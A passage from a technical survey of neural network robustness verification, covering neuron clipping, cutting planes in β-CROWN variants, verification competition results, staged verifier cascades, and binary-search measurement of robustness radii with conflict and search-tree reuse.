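In the example, fixing neuron 1 as off requires $x_1+x_2\le-1$. Relaxed clipping shrinks both inputs to the range from −1 to 0 and lowers neuron 2's upper limit from 5 to 2. The margin bound rises to 0.17, so this child is verified. With neuron 1 on, the constraint $x_1+x_2\ge-1$ cuts off a corner of the square, but the smallest box containing the rest is still the whole square, so relaxed clipping doesn't help. Complete clipping finds the true limits in both cases. The proof takes seven nodes without clipping, five with relaxed clipping and three with complete clipping.

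The fourth step limits the overhead. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer that receive complete clipping on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes:

| Neurons clipped per layer | CIFAR-100: subproblems | CIFAR-100: time (s) | TinyImageNet: subproblems | TinyImageNet: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 726 | 26.1 | 388 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 640 | 24.3 | 342 | 15.1 |
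| all | 521 | 36.5 | 278 | 22.7 |

Clipping every neuron removed about 19% more of the subproblems than clipping 20 per layer, but took 50% longer. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, clipping every neuron reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but nearly doubled the time, from 4.20 to 8.23 seconds. With 20 neurons, the time was almost unchanged at 4.24 seconds, and the verifier proved 86 images robust instead of 84.

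Clipping helps little on easy tasks. On most of the aircraft collision-avoidance tasks, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but the average time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard task, complete clipping cut the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds, and relaxed clipping alone cut it to 2.7. Another task timed out without clipping but took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. Zhou and colleagues highlight a reduction in subproblems of up to 96%, which comes from the lsnc control benchmark, where the time fell by only about a quarter, as noted in the LayerCert section.

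### Cutting planes from a MILP solver

After splitting and clipping, β-CROWN still relaxes each remaining neuron separately. Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra linear inequalities that constrain neurons jointly. An ordinary cut removes part of the relaxation without excluding any values the network can actually produce. MILP solvers generate many such cuts, some of which combine neurons from several layers.

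*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which uses these cuts without solving a linear program. It gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for a split, and includes the cut in the backward substitution. The cuts may also contain the MILP's on/off variables, which do not appear in ordinary CROWN.

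In GCP-CROWN, a MILP solver generates cuts on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. The solver works only on the root problem, without branching, so its cuts hold at every node. Branch and bound runs plain β-CROWN until the first cuts arrive, and adds new cuts as they become available without waiting for the solver. When there are more open subproblems than fit in one batch, GCP-CROWN processes those with the highest bounds first, which leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

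On the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier table, GCP-CROWN reduced the average time from β-CROWN's 118.23 seconds to 4.07 and the average number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581. It also solved the three tasks on which β-CROWN had timed out. A MILP solver with limits from α-CROWN took 335.50 seconds, so neither β-CROWN nor the MILP solver alone explains the speedup. On oval21, a harder benchmark with 30 tasks, GCP-CROWN verified 23, the same MILP method verified 15, and MN-BaB verified 10. MN-BaB uses a restricted kind of cut that relates small groups of neurons.

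The cuts do not always reduce the average time. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network called CNN-B-Adv, the share of images proved robust rose from 46.5% to 48.5%, but the average time rose from 32.2 to 57.8 seconds. Each cut adds computation at every node where the verifier uses it, even if it hardly tightens the bound. On large networks, the solver may not find any cuts before the time limit.

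### Cuts from the search itself

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid the MILP solver by turning verified subproblems into cuts. Their method is called BICCOS. Let $s_i$ be 1 when neuron $i$ is on and 0 when it is off. If the search has verified the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any remaining misclassified point must have at least one of them on, so

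$$s_1+s_3\ge1.$$

For a general verified case with the neurons in $P$ on and those in $N$ off, the cut is

$$\sum_{i\in P}s_i-\sum_{i\in N}s_i\ \le\ |P|-1.$$

Unlike an ordinary cut, this inequality excludes real inputs, but only inputs that the search has already proved safe.

Such a cut adds nothing to the rest of the same search tree, because every other branch has already given at least one of these neurons the opposite state. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen the cut by dropping neurons that were unnecessary for the proof. If turning neuron 3 off is enough to verify the case, the cut becomes $s_3\ge1$, which fixes neuron 3 as on throughout the remaining search. BICCOS also explores several shallow trees before the main search. A cut from one tree can help in another that splits different neurons.

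Zhou and colleagues later tested BICCOS and clipping on the same hardware. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks verified, the average time in seconds and the average number of subproblems.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 / 8.15 / 1,536 | 60.5 / 8.75 / 770 | 63.0 / 6.59 / 153 | 65.5 / 8.17 / 122 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 / 8.65 / 831 | 69.0 / 9.73 / 498 | 70.0 / 9.48 / 188 | 72.0 / 10.48 / 118 |
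| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 83.3 / 9.17 / 2,106 | 87.5 / 16.73 / 5,429 | 86.1 / 6.06 / 478 | 88.9 / 11.80 / 2,643 |
| oval22 | 66.7 / 29.39 / 30,950 | 83.3 / 31.72 / 12,730 | 73.3 / 28.15 / 20,191 | 90.0 / 46.48 / 14,033 |

Each method's average covers only the tasks it verified, so verifying additional hard tasks can raise a method's average even if it is faster on every task the others verified. This probably explains much of the increase on oval22, where using both methods raised the number of verified tasks from 20 to 27. It also explains how BICCOS can have a higher average number of subproblems on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

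But some of the slowdown is real overhead. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, each image has 99 and 199 rival classes, respectively. The verifier bounds these together in batches, while the cutting-plane code handles them one at a time, which Zhou and colleagues say adds significant time. For an image that β-CROWN can verify with little branching, generating cuts for many rivals may take longer than finishing the search.

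### Which tools lead

α,β-CROWN combines these methods: α-CROWN at the root, β-CROWN in the search, and cuts and clipping where they help. It won the 2025 competition, in which, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. It won again in 2026 against a larger field. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so the maximum score on the 24 benchmarks of the regular track is 2,400.

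| 2026 regular track | Score | Tasks solved (of 3,373) | Incorrect or unsupported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner's score in its first year. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck also combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on a graphics card, and adds a MILP solver. PyRAT propagates zonotopes, which are sets that track linear dependencies between neurons, and splits either inputs or ReLUs. NeuralSAT learns from contradictions in its search, as solvers for logical formulas do.

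The competition gives no extra points for speed, so a tool that takes one second scores the same as one that takes 100 if both meet the time limit. The ranking is good evidence of how many tasks a tool can solve, but it does not show which of its bounds saved the most time.

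## Running the cheap verifier first and the exact one on what remains

Most of the verifiers described so far use bounds inside the exact search. A verifier can also run the faster method first, as a separate stage, and call the exact solver only on the cases that stage leaves undecided. These cases can be individual rival classes, whole images or whole networks.

### Skipping rival classes

For each incorrect class $j$, let $r_j$ be the distance from the input to the nearest point where the network scores class $j$ at least as high as the correct class. The robustness radius is the smallest of these distances. Suppose CROWN has proved that $r_j\ge b_j$, and let $U$ be the distance to the nearest misclassified point found so far. If $b_j\ge U$, class $j$ cannot bring the radius below $U$, so the exact solver can skip it.

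In an illustrative case with nine rivals, A to I, an attack has found a misclassified point at distance 0.045. The verifier takes the rivals in order of their lower bounds.

| Rival | Lower bound | $U$ at this point | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.031 | 0.045 | solves exactly, finds 0.038 |
| B | 0.036 | 0.038 | solves exactly, finds nothing closer than 0.038 |
| C | 0.044 | 0.038 | skips |
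| D to I | 0.050, 0.052, 0.060, 0.071, 0.080, 0.095 | 0.038 | skips all six |

The radius is 0.038, and the verifier has solved two classes exactly instead of nine. The exact solve for B can also be short, because it only needs to check distances between 0.036 and 0.038.

The order can change how many of A, B and C the verifier has to solve. Suppose the exact distances are 0.047 for B and 0.049 for C. If the verifier solves C and then B, neither result lowers $U$ below 0.045, so it has to solve A as well.

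Checking rivals in ascending order of lower bound minimizes the number of exact solves. A rival whose bound is below the true radius needs an exact solve in any order, because $U$ never falls below that radius. A rival whose bound is above the radius comes after the nearest rival, whose bound can't exceed the radius. By then $U$ equals the radius, so the verifier skips the later rival. In the example, only A and B have bounds below 0.038, so the verifier would need only two exact solves even without the attack. The attack still helps by limiting the search for A to distances below 0.045.

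The rule is much less effective when the bounds are loose. On the smallest MNIST network that Weng and colleagues tested, Fast-Lin's average bound was 40% of the exact distance. If every rival's bound were that loose, the verifier could skip only rivals at least 2.5 times as far away as the nearest one.

The rule works very well when the bounds are tight, as they are for nearest-prototype classifiers. Such a classifier stores labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, compute its exact robustness radius. A misclassified point must be closer to some wrong-class prototype $w_j$ than to every prototype of the correct class, which gives one quadratic program per wrong prototype in the $\ell_2$ norm. Keeping only the constraint for $w_i$, the correct-class prototype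 nearest to the input $z$, gives a lower bound in closed form. If $z$ is at distance $d_i$ from $w_i$ and $d_j$ from $w_j$, and the two prototypes are a distance $D$ apart, the bound is

$$s_j=\frac{d_j^2-d_i^2}{2D}.$$

This is the distance from $z$ to the plane halfway between the two prototypes. The algorithm starts with the prototype that has the smallest $s_j$. If the nearest point on its plane also satisfies the omitted constraints, the bound is exact and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it solves that prototype's quadratic program, then solves the others only where $s_j$ is below the best distance so far. It also abandons a program as soon as the dual value, which is a lower bound, exceeds that distance.

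On CIFAR-10, each input had 1,152 wrong prototypes. The bound alone gave the exact radius for 73% of the correctly classified images, and the remaining images needed an average of only 1.35 quadratic programs each. On an MNIST classifier, this simple bound averaged 1.86, compared with 1.96 for a version that also used the valid pixel range and 1.99 for the exact radius.

### Checking the likeliest rival first

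At a fixed radius, a single adversarial example proves that the image is not robust, so the verifier should start with the rival class most likely to yield one. If the image is robust, the verifier has to rule out every rival, and the order doesn't change how many it checks.

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) first bounds each class's score over the ball by carrying linear formulas through the network. If the correct class scores at least $l_y$ and rival $j$ scores at most $u_j$, the rival's affinity is $u_j-l_y$. A rival with negative affinity cannot outscore the correct class anywhere in the ball, so the method drops it. It passes the remaining rivals to an existing verifier in descending order of affinity and stops at the first adversarial example.

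In one example from the paper, the correct class scores between 1 and 14. The three rivals score between 4 and 24, between −4 and 8, and between −11 and 0. The first two have affinities of 23 and 7. The method drops the third because its highest possible score is below the correct class's lowest. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them would give tighter limits of 12 and 2 on how far the two remaining rivals can lead.

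The most likely rival class can change with the radius, so ranking rivals by their scores on the unchanged image would be simpler but would miss this change. For one image of a 7, ranking by affinity puts 3 first at radius 5 and 9 first at radius 7 (the radii are apparently on a pixel scale from 0 to 255). At radius 3, the method rules out every rival, which completes the proof of robustness.

The method can save time by dropping rival classes that cannot outscore the original class or by ordering the ones that remain. Neurify, one of the four verifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, already drops such classes, so it gains only from the ordering. Its gain, measured as the time saved divided by the new running time, was at most 4.55. MIPVerify benefited from both, and its gain reached 36.63.

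DeepZ is the opposite case, an incomplete verifier that can prove robustness but can't confirm an adversarial example. The search continues when DeepZ fails to rule out a rival class, so it saves time only through the rivals it does rule out. The table gives the total time for 99 images on a network with 48 hidden neurons.

| Radius | DeepZ alone (s) | With eager falsification (s) | Images proved robust |
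|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.22 | 1.43 | 96 |
| 3 | 19.42 | 7.97 | 90 |
| 5 | 19.50 | 16.21 | 54 |
| 7 | 19.57 | 19.21 | 24 |
| 9 | 19.63 | 19.70 | 6 |
| 11 | 19.81 | 19.86 | 0 |

The saving disappears as the radius grows, because the score ranges widen until nearly every rival class's range overlaps with that of the correct class. The largest speedup, 218-fold, came from a convolutional network on which the first stage ruled out every rival for all 100 images. The total time fell from 2,362 to 11 seconds because almost nothing was left for DeepZ to process.

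*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) apply the same idea inside a search tree. They use a subproblem's depth and margin bound to estimate how likely it is to contain an adversarial example, and use these estimates to guide the search. GCP-CROWN explores the subproblems with the highest bounds first, which is better suited to robust images, where the verifier has to settle every subproblem anyway.

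### Hybrid MILP: a short branch-and-bound run, then many small programs

On some networks, giving branch and bound more time decides very few of the images it had left undecided. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* compares α,β-CROWN at three time limits with a two-stage verifier called Hybrid MILP. Each cell gives the share of 100 images left undecided and the average time per image in seconds.

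| Network, $\ell_\infty$ radius | α,β-CROWN, 10 s limit | 30 s limit | 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100, 0.026 | 57% / 6.9 | 55% / 18.9 | 50% / 1,026 | 13% / 46 |
| MNIST 5 × 200, 0.015 | 50% / 6.5 | 47% / 17 | 46% / 930 | 8% / 71 |
| MNIST 8 × 100, 0.026 | 63% / 7.2 | 58% / 20 | 58% / 1,163 | 15% / 61 |
| MNIST 8 × 200, 0.015 | 56% / 6.8 | 55% / 18 | 54% / 1,083 | 8% / 78 |
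| MNIST 6 × 500, 0.035 | 53% / 6.4 | 51% / 16 | 50% / 1,002 | 10% / 402 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 28% / 4.3 | 22% / 8.7 | 20% / 373 | 11% / 417 |

Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most five more images on any network and none on the 8 × 100 one. On the 5 × 100 network, the extra time came to about 5.6 hours per additional image settled. Nearly all of it went to images that remained undecided.

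Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN for up to 10 seconds, or 30 on the two largest networks. It sends the undecided images to a second stage called partial MILP, which works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, a small MILP finds the largest and smallest possible input, and the programs for the next layer use these limits. Only a few selected neurons, called open neurons, keep their on/off variables, while the rest use the triangle relaxation.

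With $K$ open neurons, a program needs at most $2^K$ linear programs. The time still rises steeply with $K$. For the third layer of the 5 × 100 network, on one image, the results were:

| Open neurons | Time (s) | Average distance between limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| all 116 | 3,300 | 0.895 |

Opening 20 neurons gives 71% of the possible improvement in just over 1% of the time, so the choice of neurons matters a lot.

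Hybrid MILP makes this choice with solution-aware scoring. To find an upper limit for some target neuron, it first solves the linear program with no neurons open. The solution gives every earlier neuron an input $\hat z$ and an output $\hat h$, but because of the relaxation $\hat h$ may be larger than $\max(0,\hat z)$. For a neuron in the layer just before the target, connected to it with weight $w$, the score is

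$$w\,\big(\hat h-\max(0,\hat z)\big).$$

Suppose a neuron has limits −2 and 2 and weight 3. If its input in the solution is 0 and its output is 1, on the upper line, the score is 3. If the input is 2, the score is 0 because the upper line meets the ReLU there. A negative weight also gives 0, because the linear program's solution then has the smallest possible output, which is already correct. An older rule, which multiplies the absolute weight by the distance between the limits, gives 12 in the first two cases, although opening the neuron would not improve the limit in the second.

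For a neuron one layer further back, the method replaces $\hat h$ with the correct output and estimates how that change would affect the target, given which neurons in between are on or off in the solution. The score is never less than the improvement from opening that neuron alone. Opening only a neuron with score 0 therefore brings no improvement, although that neuron may become useful once opening another one changes the solution.

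On one CIFAR-10 image, solution-aware scoring needed 10 open neurons to match the precision that a rule adapted from FSB reached with 22. In another comparison, it needed only 4 to match the older rule's 24. On the fully connected networks, Hybrid MILP opens at least 48 neurons for each program in the second layer, at least 21 in the third and progressively fewer after that, because the programs grow with depth. It opens at least 14 for each output.

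Most neurons stay relaxed with these settings, so Hybrid MILP is not an exact verifier, and an image remains undecided if the second stage fails. Hybrid MILP still decided far more images than α,β-CROWN did with the 2,000-second limit. It took much less time on five of the six networks and slightly longer on CNN-B-Adv.

The comparison with Refined β-CROWN is closer. It computes accurate limits with full MILPs before branching, and left 13, 9, 21 and 16% undecided on the four smallest networks, in 80 to 102 seconds. It did almost as well as Hybrid MILP on the two five-layer networks, so much of the improvement there probably comes simply from using MILPs to tighten limits. Choosing neurons carefully helps more on the eight-layer networks, and makes the method usable on the two largest, where Refined β-CROWN could not run. The tests leave out GCP-CROWN because its MILP solver was not available.

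### Cascades of incomplete verifiers

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) runs several verifiers in a fixed order, from fastest to slowest, and stops as soon as one proves the image robust. All the verifiers are incomplete, so an image that none of them proves robust may still be robust. Such a cascade therefore can't replace an exact verifier, but it can reduce the number of images that need one.

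The main cascade runs LP-cert, which uses a linear relaxation, and then SDP-cert, which uses a semidefinite one. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested it on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons, one trained with a semidefinite regulariser and the other with the linear relaxation. Times are in minutes per image.

| Training, radius | LP-cert proves | SDP-cert proves | Cascade proves | SDP-cert time | Cascade time | Attack succeeds |
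|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite, 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 328.98 | 190.80 | 10% |
| Semidefinite, 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 318.27 | 273.71 | 16% |
| Semidefinite, 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 295.75 | 254.34 | 28% |
| Semidefinite, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 155.89 | 134.06 | 58% |
| Linear, 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 328.98 | 59.22 | 12% |

The time saved matches the share of images that LP-cert settles: 42% on the first network at radius 0.1, 14% at the larger radii and 82% on the second network. The match is too close for separately measured times, since each cascade time equals SDP-cert's average multiplied by the share of images left, with LP-cert's own time counted as zero. This calculation assumes that the remaining images take no longer than average. SDP-cert also has identical times and success rates for the two networks, which casts doubt on the 82% saving.

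At radius 0.25, the cascade proved 14 percentage points more images robust than SDP-cert alone. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues explain that SDP-cert's solver often fails to converge, so a looser verifier can prove an image robust when a tighter one fails.

Together, the proofs and the attack settled at least 94% of the images in every row, so an exact verifier added as a last stage would have had at most 6% left to check.

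A cascade can waste time by sending a whole image to the next stage when only one rival is unresolved. For one image of an 8, a looser version of SDP-cert ruled out every rival except 2. Running the full SDP-cert on all nine rivals took 338 minutes, only 42 of them on the 2. Maleki and colleagues, in their paper on second-order cone relaxations, address this with class-optimized robust evaluation (CORE), which runs a separate cascade for each rival and stops at the first rival that no stage can rule out. On the fully connected MNIST network, versions of CORE matched SDP-cert's verified accuracy and took up to 86.30% less time. On images it can't verify, CORE might stop sooner if it checked the rivals in order of affinity.

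Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, search for training settings that balance ordinary accuracy against provable robustness. Exact verification of every candidate network would take too long, so they guide the search with a fast incomplete verifier and use exact verification for the final assessment. Unlike skipping a rival class, filtering whole networks this way can change the outcome, because a network that the search rejected might have ranked higher under exact verification.

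### When a first stage is wasted

The rule for a single bound, $c<pT$, also applies to whole stages. An early stage saves time only if the share of images it settles is larger than its running time divided by the next stage's running time.

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues also split SDP-cert into three stages, first leaving out some of its constraints and then adding them back in steps. Each cell shows the share of images proved robust and the minutes taken per image.

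| Radius | Loosest version | Middle version | Full SDP-cert | Time for all three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% / 103.56 | 88% / 152.41 | 88% / 328.98 | 231.43 |
| 0.15 | 0% / 25.57 | 84% / 144.11 | 84% / 318.27 | 220.60 |
| 0.2 | 0% / 18.26 | 66% / 121.40 | 66% / 295.75 | 240.22 |
| 0.25 | 0% / 17.92 | 22% / 66.24 | 22% / 155.89 | 205.75 |

At radii of 0.15 and above, the loosest version settles no images, so running it wastes time. At 0.1 it settles 42% of them but takes 68% as long as the middle version, so running it first is still slower than skipping it. The middle version alone would have been the best choice at every radius, because the full version never proved any more images robust.

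At radius 0.25, the three-stage sequence takes 32% longer than running the full SDP-cert alone, although the paper's results table lists this as a speedup. Dropping the loosest version would not be enough to make the sequence faster than the full SDP-cert, because the middle version takes 42% as long as the full one but settles only 22% of the images.

A very fast first stage risks wasting much less time. On the 48-neuron network, eager falsification's sorting step took 0.05 or 0.06 seconds for all 99 images, while DeepZ took almost 20 seconds. Even at radius 11, where sorting saved no time, it added well under 1% to the running time.

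The same comparison helps set the time limit for a first stage that can stop at any time. On the 5 × 100 network, raising α,β-CROWN's limit from 10 to 30 seconds adds 1,200 seconds over 100 images and settles two more. Hybrid MILP's second stage takes about 69 seconds per image there, so the longer limit would save only about 140 seconds in that stage. On CNN-B-Adv, the same change adds 440 seconds and settles six more images. The second stage takes about 31 minutes per image on that network, so the longer limit saves roughly three hours there, assuming those six images would have taken the average time.

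## Measuring the radius through repeated queries

An exact verifier that answers only yes-or-no questions can still measure the radius by binary search. The search works like the one for CROWN's certified radius, except that the upper end of the range is now a radius at which a misclassified point exists, not just one at which a proof failed. Each query tests the middle of the range. Starting from a range from $a$ to $b$, reaching precision $\delta$ takes

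$$\Big\lceil \log_2\frac{b-a}{\delta}\Big\rceil\ \text{queries.}$$

At a precision of 0.001, searching the range from 0 to 0.4 takes nine queries. If CROWN proves robustness at 0.02 and an attack finds a misclassified point at 0.05, the search takes only five.

### What the starting bracket saves

Suppose the true radius is 0.037. The two searches then test these radii:

| Query | Starting from 0 to 0.4 | Answer | Starting from 0.02 to 0.05 | Answer |
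|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | not robust | 0.035 | robust |
| 2 | 0.1 | not robust | 0.0425 | not robust |
| 3 | 0.05 | not robust | 0.0388 | not robust |
| 4 | 0.025 | robust | 0.0369 | robust |
| 5 | 0.0375 | not robust | 0.0378 | not robust |
| 6 | 0.0313 | robust | | |
| 7 | 0.0344 | robust | | |
| 8 | 0.0359 | robust | | |
| 9 | 0.0367 | robust | | |

The bracket removes 44% of the queries but probably far less of the running time. The first four queries of the longer search narrow the range to 0.025–0.05, about the same range that CROWN and the attack provide. The attack's misclassified point already settles the queries at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and at 0.025 the margin is probably still large enough for a short proof. The later queries are much closer to the true radius. If each of the nine queries took twice as long as the one before, skipping the first four would save about 3% of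 the time.

A verifier that begins every query with an attack and CROWN gains even less from the bracket, because these two steps usually settle any radius outside it without a search. The bracket helps more when every query takes about the same time. This can happen when building the integer program takes most of the time, as it did for MIPVerify on one robustly trained network.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, found that queries near the true radius can be very slow. On three small MNIST networks, they tested radii up to 0.4 in steps of 0.02, then used steps of 0.002 to approach, from both sides, the point where the answer changes. With a limit of one hour per query, 474 of 798 queries timed out, many of them close to that point. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) creates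 hard tests by setting the radius just below the distance to a known boundary point. A smaller gap leaves α,β-CROWN less margin for its proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* chooses its benchmark radii with a similar binary search, checking the size of the search tree at each step, presumably to avoid problems too easy to show differences between verifiers.

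A query that times out moves neither end of the range. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, respond by trying a point a quarter of the way up the range, then one three quarters of the way up, and then points still closer to the ends. When the answer is "not robust", the verifier returns an adversarial example that may be closer to the input than the tested radius, so they can lower the upper end to the example's distance. If the query at 0.0425 returned an example at distance 0.038, the search could skip the query at 0.0388.

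### What one query can pass to the next

The balls in a binary search all have the same centre, so the queries repeat work. For example, a proof at radius 0.0369 covers the whole ball of radius 0.035 again. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this repetition by building the minimisation into the Marabou verifier, so that a single search finds the nearest misclassified point. This method was faster than binary search. It did better on some problems and worse on others than MIPVerify, which can also minimise the distance directly.

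Binary search works with any exact verifier, and the verifier can reuse some results from earlier queries. Elsaleh and colleagues save conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. A conflict at radius $r$ means that no input within $r$ both has those neuron states and is misclassified. A smaller ball contains only inputs from the larger one, so the conflict also holds at every smaller radius. Elsaleh and colleagues call this monotonicity of infeasibility.

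A conflict found at one radius may not hold at a larger one. In the two-input network with margin $2-h_1-h_2$, the true radius around the origin is 1. At radius 0.8, the verifier can rule out the case with both neurons on, because the margin there is $2-2x_1\ge0.4$. At radius 1.2, the same case contains the point $(1.1,\,0)$, where the margin is −0.2, so a verifier that reused the conflict could miss a real adversarial example. The case with both neurons off has margin 2 everywhere, so a conflict for it found at 1.2 is valid at 0.8.

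Other information follows similar rules:

| Information from an earlier query | At a smaller radius | At a larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on neurons, lower bounds on the margin | valid, but looser than necessary | may be wrong |
| Conflicts | valid | may be wrong |
| Cutting planes | valid | may be wrong |
| Adversarial example | may lie outside the ball | valid |
| List of neurons to split | usable, if the verifier bounds each case again | usable, if the verifier bounds each case again |

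A binary search can therefore reuse conflicts only from queries that end with "not robust" or time out, because after proving robustness at some radius it tests only larger radii. In the five-query search above, the queries at 0.0388, 0.0369 and 0.0378 can use conflicts from 0.0425, and the last two can also use those from 0.0388. The proofs at 0.035 and 0.0369 contribute none, even though a proof of robustness has to rule out every case. A search for an adversarial example stops as soon as it finds one and may have recorded few conflicts by then.

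### Reusing conflicts in Marabou

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou. A SAT solver, which solves logical formulas, stores the conflicts. At each node of the search tree, Marabou propagates bounds as usual, then sends the SAT solver the neuron states fixed so far. If they contain a known conflict, Marabou discards the node. The SAT solver can also deduce new states. For example, suppose an earlier query ruled out the combination of neuron 1 on, neuron 4 off and neuron 7 on. If the current branch has neuron 1 on and neuron 4 off, then neuron 7 must be off.

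The test used 1,000 MNIST images and a fully connected network from the verification competition, with a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image by 26%, from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and raised the number of images with a measured radius from 160 to 185. More than 80% of the images remained unsolved with or without reuse.

Marabou recorded an average of 107.4 conflicts per image, but used earlier ones to discard a node or fix a neuron only 8.2 times. One likely reason is that Marabou stores every neuron state on the path to a discarded node, including states the proof did not need. A long conflict applies only when a later search makes nearly the same splits. BICCOS, described in the section on branch and bound, shortens its cuts by dropping unnecessary neurons. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this kind of shortening to future work because it takes extra computation.

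Conflict reuse worked better in a second task, checking a safety property of a spacecraft controller with Marabou. Whenever a query timed out, Marabou cut its input region in half and tried again. Each half lies inside the original region, so every conflict found there still applies. Over 491 problems, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Earlier conflicts took effect only 1.7 times per problem on average, but discarding one node near the top of a search tree can remove a large part of the search.

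### Reusing search trees in a MILP solver

Bosman and colleagues reuse information inside the MILP solver. They use SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that can save its search tree and cutting planes. Each linear program in the tree gives a lower bound that is a linear function of the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. In their encoding, a new radius changes only these constants. SYMPHONY can therefore substitute the new radius into the old bound formulas to get a valid bound for every saved node before solving any new linear programs.

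Each pair of queries follows a step of a binary search, moving from a robust radius to a larger one or from a non-robust radius to a smaller one. The times are averages for the second query in each pair.

| Earlier query → new query | Network | Pairs | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust, larger radius | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 | −97.0% |
| Robust → robust, larger radius | 256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 | −88.6% |
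| Robust → robust, larger radius | 256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 | −95.8% |
| Not robust → not robust, smaller radius | 256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 | +415.5% |

The warm start helped most when the radius grew, which is also when conclusions from earlier queries are least reliable. Two robust radii for the same image probably need similar splits, so SYMPHONY can reuse the saved tree instead of finding them again. However, Bosman and colleagues note that cuts can become invalid when the ball grows, and they don't report comparing the warm-started answers with the original ones. Without that comparison, it is hard to rule out that some of the speedup came from invalid cuts.

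When both radii were non-robust, the warm start was slower in 116 of 120 pairs. These queries were fairly quick from scratch because the solver can stop at the first adversarial example. A large saved tree may give the solver more nodes to process before it finds one. All 120 pairs came from one network, so this result may not be typical.

According to the paper's conclusion, warm starts solved 300 of the 474 queries that had timed out, though the counts in its results table add up to 255. Of those 255, 191 started from another radius for the same image, and the rest from a different image or network. The table lists no failed attempts among the 191 pairs, so it probably leaves out warm starts that also timed out. The pairs also overlap heavily, since the 968 in the first row come from only 104 robust results on at most ten images. An image with many robust radii is therefore counted many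 times.

Bosman and colleagues warn that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art solver for this task and that their setup does not use bound propagation. The setup also does not run an attack, which may explain why many queries they expected to be non-robust timed out.

### Keeping the splits and computing new bounds

A verifier can also keep only the list of splits and recompute every bound. This is safe because the final branches of a search tree cover all possible neuron states. If the verifier proves the property in each final branch, it has proved the property for the whole ball, even if the tree came from a different query.

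*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses this in IVAN, a verifier for networks that have changed slightly, for example because their weights now have fewer digits. IVAN takes the tree from the original network, removes splits that barely improved the bound, and starts from the final branches of the smaller tree. When it splits further, it favours splits that worked well before. In a small example from the paper, verifying the changed network from scratch requires computing nine bounds. Starting from the old tree's final branches requires five, and removing one poor split first reduces this to three.

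On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, IVAN was on average (geometric mean) 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch. Its best result was on a hard problem, where it shrank a tree of 345 nodes to 28 and cut the time from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds. It was slightly slower on easy problems. In one test, reusing the old tree without removing any splits took a third longer than starting from scratch. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 5 or 10%, IVAN sometimes took nearly twice as long as a fresh search. A verifier that reuses an old tree must bound all of the tree's final branches, even if a few new splits would have been enough.

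IVAN keeps the radius fixed, but its method would also be valid if the radius grew or shrank. It would suit the last few queries of a binary search well, because their radii differ by only a few thousandths.

### Verifying several images together

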